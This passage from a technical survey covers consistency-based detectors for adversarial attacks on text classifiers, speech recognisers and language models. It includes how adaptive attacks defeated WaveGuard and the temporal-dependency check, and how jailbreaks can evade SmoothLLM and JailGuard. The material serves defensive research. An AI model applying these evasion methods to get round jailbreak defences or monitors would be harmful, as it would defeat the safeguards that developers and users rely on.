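Removing either substituted word restores the correct label. The detector sorts the scores for the whole text and passes them to a classifier made of small decision trees, trained on clean and attacked examples. The table below compares the two detectors' success with a DistilBERT classifier. Both detectors were set up using PWWS attacks on IMDb reviews. The BAE attack uses a language model to find substitutes that fit their context.

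| Texts and attack | Caught by replacing rare words | Caught by removing words |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, PWWS | 82.7% | 94.2% |
| IMDb, BAE | 50.2% | 96.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, PWWS | 67.8% | 85.1% |

The last row makes word removal look better than it is. Rotten Tomatoes reviews are short, and the classifier's prediction for a clean one may depend on a single word such as "brilliant". The published scores imply that word removal flagged more than a third of the clean reviews in this test, compared with about a tenth in a similar test on IMDb. In a later test on Rotten Tomatoes, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) measured only 55.5% to 77.1% for word removal, depending on the classifier, and 81.8% to 83.7% for replacing rare words.

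Word removal also runs the classifier once for each word and once for the full text, so a 200-word review needs 201 runs, while replacing rare words needs two. *RTD-Guard* (2026) describes word removal as query-intensive for this reason. Mosca and colleagues designed word removal for attacks on whole words and say it doesn't cover altered characters, although *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lists it as suitable for both. Mosca and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work.

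Rusert studied an attacker who wants to trigger the detector while the classifier stays correct. Human moderators would waste time on the alarms and might stop trusting them. On the altered texts, the detectors' accuracy fell by an average of 38.7 percentage points for word removal and 62.3 for replacing rare words, while the classifiers became slightly more accurate. Rusert counts these alarms as errors, even though the attacker had altered the texts. A simple check of the classifier's confidence recovered much of the lost accuracy.

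### Comparing transcripts

An attack on a speech recogniser usually adds a faint sound that makes it transcribe a phrase of the attacker's choice. In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) transcribe a recording before and after an audio transformation and compare the two transcripts. Their measure is the character error rate:

CER = edit distance / length of the longer transcript

The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one transcript into the other. The transcript of one attacked recording was "hey google", but after most of the transformations it was the original sentence, "this is no place for you". The second transcript is 14 characters longer, so the edit distance is at least 14 and the error rate is at least 14/24, or 58%. The transcript of one clean recording stayed the same after every transformation.

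Three of the transformations are simple: rounding the sound wave's values, lowering its sampling rate and filtering out some frequencies. The other two rebuild the recording from a compact description of the speech. Mel inversion keeps only the loudness of frequency bands spaced to match human hearing and estimates a new sound wave from it. Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes the sound with a filter that imitates the human vocal tract.

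All five detectors were at least 95% accurate against oblivious attacks that aimed for a particular phrase. Accuracy was 83% to 92% against an attack that only garbled the transcript, because a garbled sentence is closer to the original than an unrelated command.

Hussain and colleagues then attacked their own detector with an objective that rewards the chosen phrase in both transcripts. They approximated the gradients of the simpler transformations and wrote differentiable versions of the more complex ones. They measured perturbation size by the L-infinity norm, with audio samples ranging from −32,768 to 32,767. Without a detector, the attack needed an average perturbation of 81.

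| Transformation | Attacker's limit | Average perturbation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | 0.45 |
| Rounding | 500 | 215 | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | 500 | 342 | 0.31 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | 0.97 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | 0.48 |

The simple transformations failed completely. An attacker could defeat Mel inversion only by adding sound that peaked at about 18% of the speech's peak, which a listener would easily hear.

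The results for Mel inversion and LPC may still be too favourable. With a limit of 500, the attack on Mel inversion produced the chosen phrase in the untransformed recording only 34% of the time, although a perturbation of 81 is normally enough. The AUROC of 0.97 therefore includes many failed attacks. The attack gave both transcripts equal weight, and Hussain and colleagues don't report trying other weights. It also aimed for an exact match in both, which is more than an attacker needs. With a limit of 4,000, the detector did no better than guessing, even though only 31% of the transformed recordings gave the exact phrase.

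Edit distance also ignores meaning, because it only counts character changes. For example, "do not pay" and "do now pay" differ by one character in ten, so a threshold that allows ordinary transcription errors could also allow this change.

### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, cut the recording instead of transforming it. They transcribe the first half and compare the result with the start of the full transcript. For a clean recording, the full transcript began "then good bye said the rats" and the first half alone gave "then good bye said the raps". An attacked recording gave "this is an adversarial example" in full, but its first half gave "thes on adequate". The attacker had chosen the perturbation for its effect on the whole recording, so the first half of the perturbation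 didn't produce the first half of the phrase.

The check had an AUROC of 0.936 on one set of recordings and 0.930 on another. Yang and colleagues tested several adaptive attacks, the strongest of which optimised the full recording and its opening part together. When the attacker and defender both used the first half, the AUROC fell to 0.607. When the attacker prepared for the first half but the defender used the first two thirds, the AUROC was 0.957. Yang and colleagues concluded that choosing the cut at random made the check robust.

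This defence was one of the thirteen that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues later circumvented. They were suspicious because the original attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the perturbation. Their own attack covered three cutting points at once, which also worked for the points in between. It produced the chosen phrase and fooled the randomised detector every time. The median perturbation rose only from 41 to 46, measured on the same scale as WaveGuard's.

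### Varying a prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce material that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks stop working when a few characters change. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses this weakness by making several copies of a prompt, changing random characters in each and collecting the model's responses.

The responses are free text and will rarely match word for word, so the defender can't count changed labels directly. SmoothLLM replaces the class label with a verdict. A judge decides whether each response complies with a forbidden request, and the majority verdict decides the outcome. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the chance that the vote stops an attack. If each of N copies independently defeats the attack with probability α, the chance is

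Σ_{t=⌈N/2⌉}^{N} C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

With five copies, it is 94% for α = 0.8 but only 32% for α = 0.4, so voting weakens the defense when most copies of the jailbreak still work.

The original guarantee calculates α on the assumption that changing at least k characters of the attacker's added text always defeats the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes "always" to a probability of at least 1 − ε. Cohen and colleagues' certificate for images covers every perturbation up to a certain size, but both of these guarantees depend on how fragile a given attack is, so they don't cover a jailbreak written to survive changed characters. However, Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM resisted adaptive versions of one automated attack.

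Random typing errors can also make an ordinary request harder to understand. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) instead changes the prompt in ways that preserve its meaning, and reports a better balance between safety and normal performance than the other defences it tested.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, measure how much the responses differ instead of using the verdict. They use 18 ways of altering text or images, and combine several by default. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) describes a version that measures the similarity in meaning of every pair of responses, converts the similarities into Kullback–Leibler divergences and raises an alarm if the largest exceeds 0.02 for text or 0.025 for images. The largest divergence should be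 high if the model refuses three altered copies of a jailbreak and answers a fourth, but low if it gives similar answers to all four, in which case the jailbreak passes. A harmless request for a short story could cause a false alarm, because four good stories may have little in common.

Evaluations of language-model defences have often been weaker than those of image defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) finds that researchers no longer run strong adaptive tests on most defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks, and commonly reuse fixed collections of old attack prompts. It also argues that tests should include human attackers, who regularly find jailbreaks that automated searches miss.

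### Cost, meaning and correctness

The table compares the resources each check requires and how it affects clean inputs. Most of the evidence in the last column is about changed outputs, which only indirectly indicate changed meaning.

| Check | Extra computation | Effect on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing rare words | One run | RoBERTa's accuracy falls by 0.2 points on IMDb and 1.8 on SST-2 |
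| Removing words | One run per word | Few false alarms on long reviews, many on short ones |
| WaveGuard with Mel inversion | One transcription and about 0.6 seconds | Very few false alarms at thresholds that catch most oblivious targeted attacks |
| First half of a recording | About half a transcription | The cut can fall in the middle of a word |
| SmoothLLM | One full response per copy | Small but noticeable loss of performance |

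Checking language models takes the most computation, because they normally run once for every token (a word or part of a word) they write. Ten responses of 400 tokens each take about 4,000 runs, compared with 400 for a single response.

In all three domains, an output can be stable and wrong. Yang and colleagues' check reached an AUROC of 0.936 on a set of recordings where their speech recogniser had a word error rate of 27.5% on the clean audio. Many clean transcripts must therefore have contained errors, but they were consistent enough for the check to tell them from attacked ones. A text classifier that misreads sarcasm may keep the wrong label whichever word the defender removes. SmoothLLM's vote is on whether a language model's response is objectionable, so a harmless falsehood passes. A false answer also passes JailGuard if the model repeats it for every version of the prompt.
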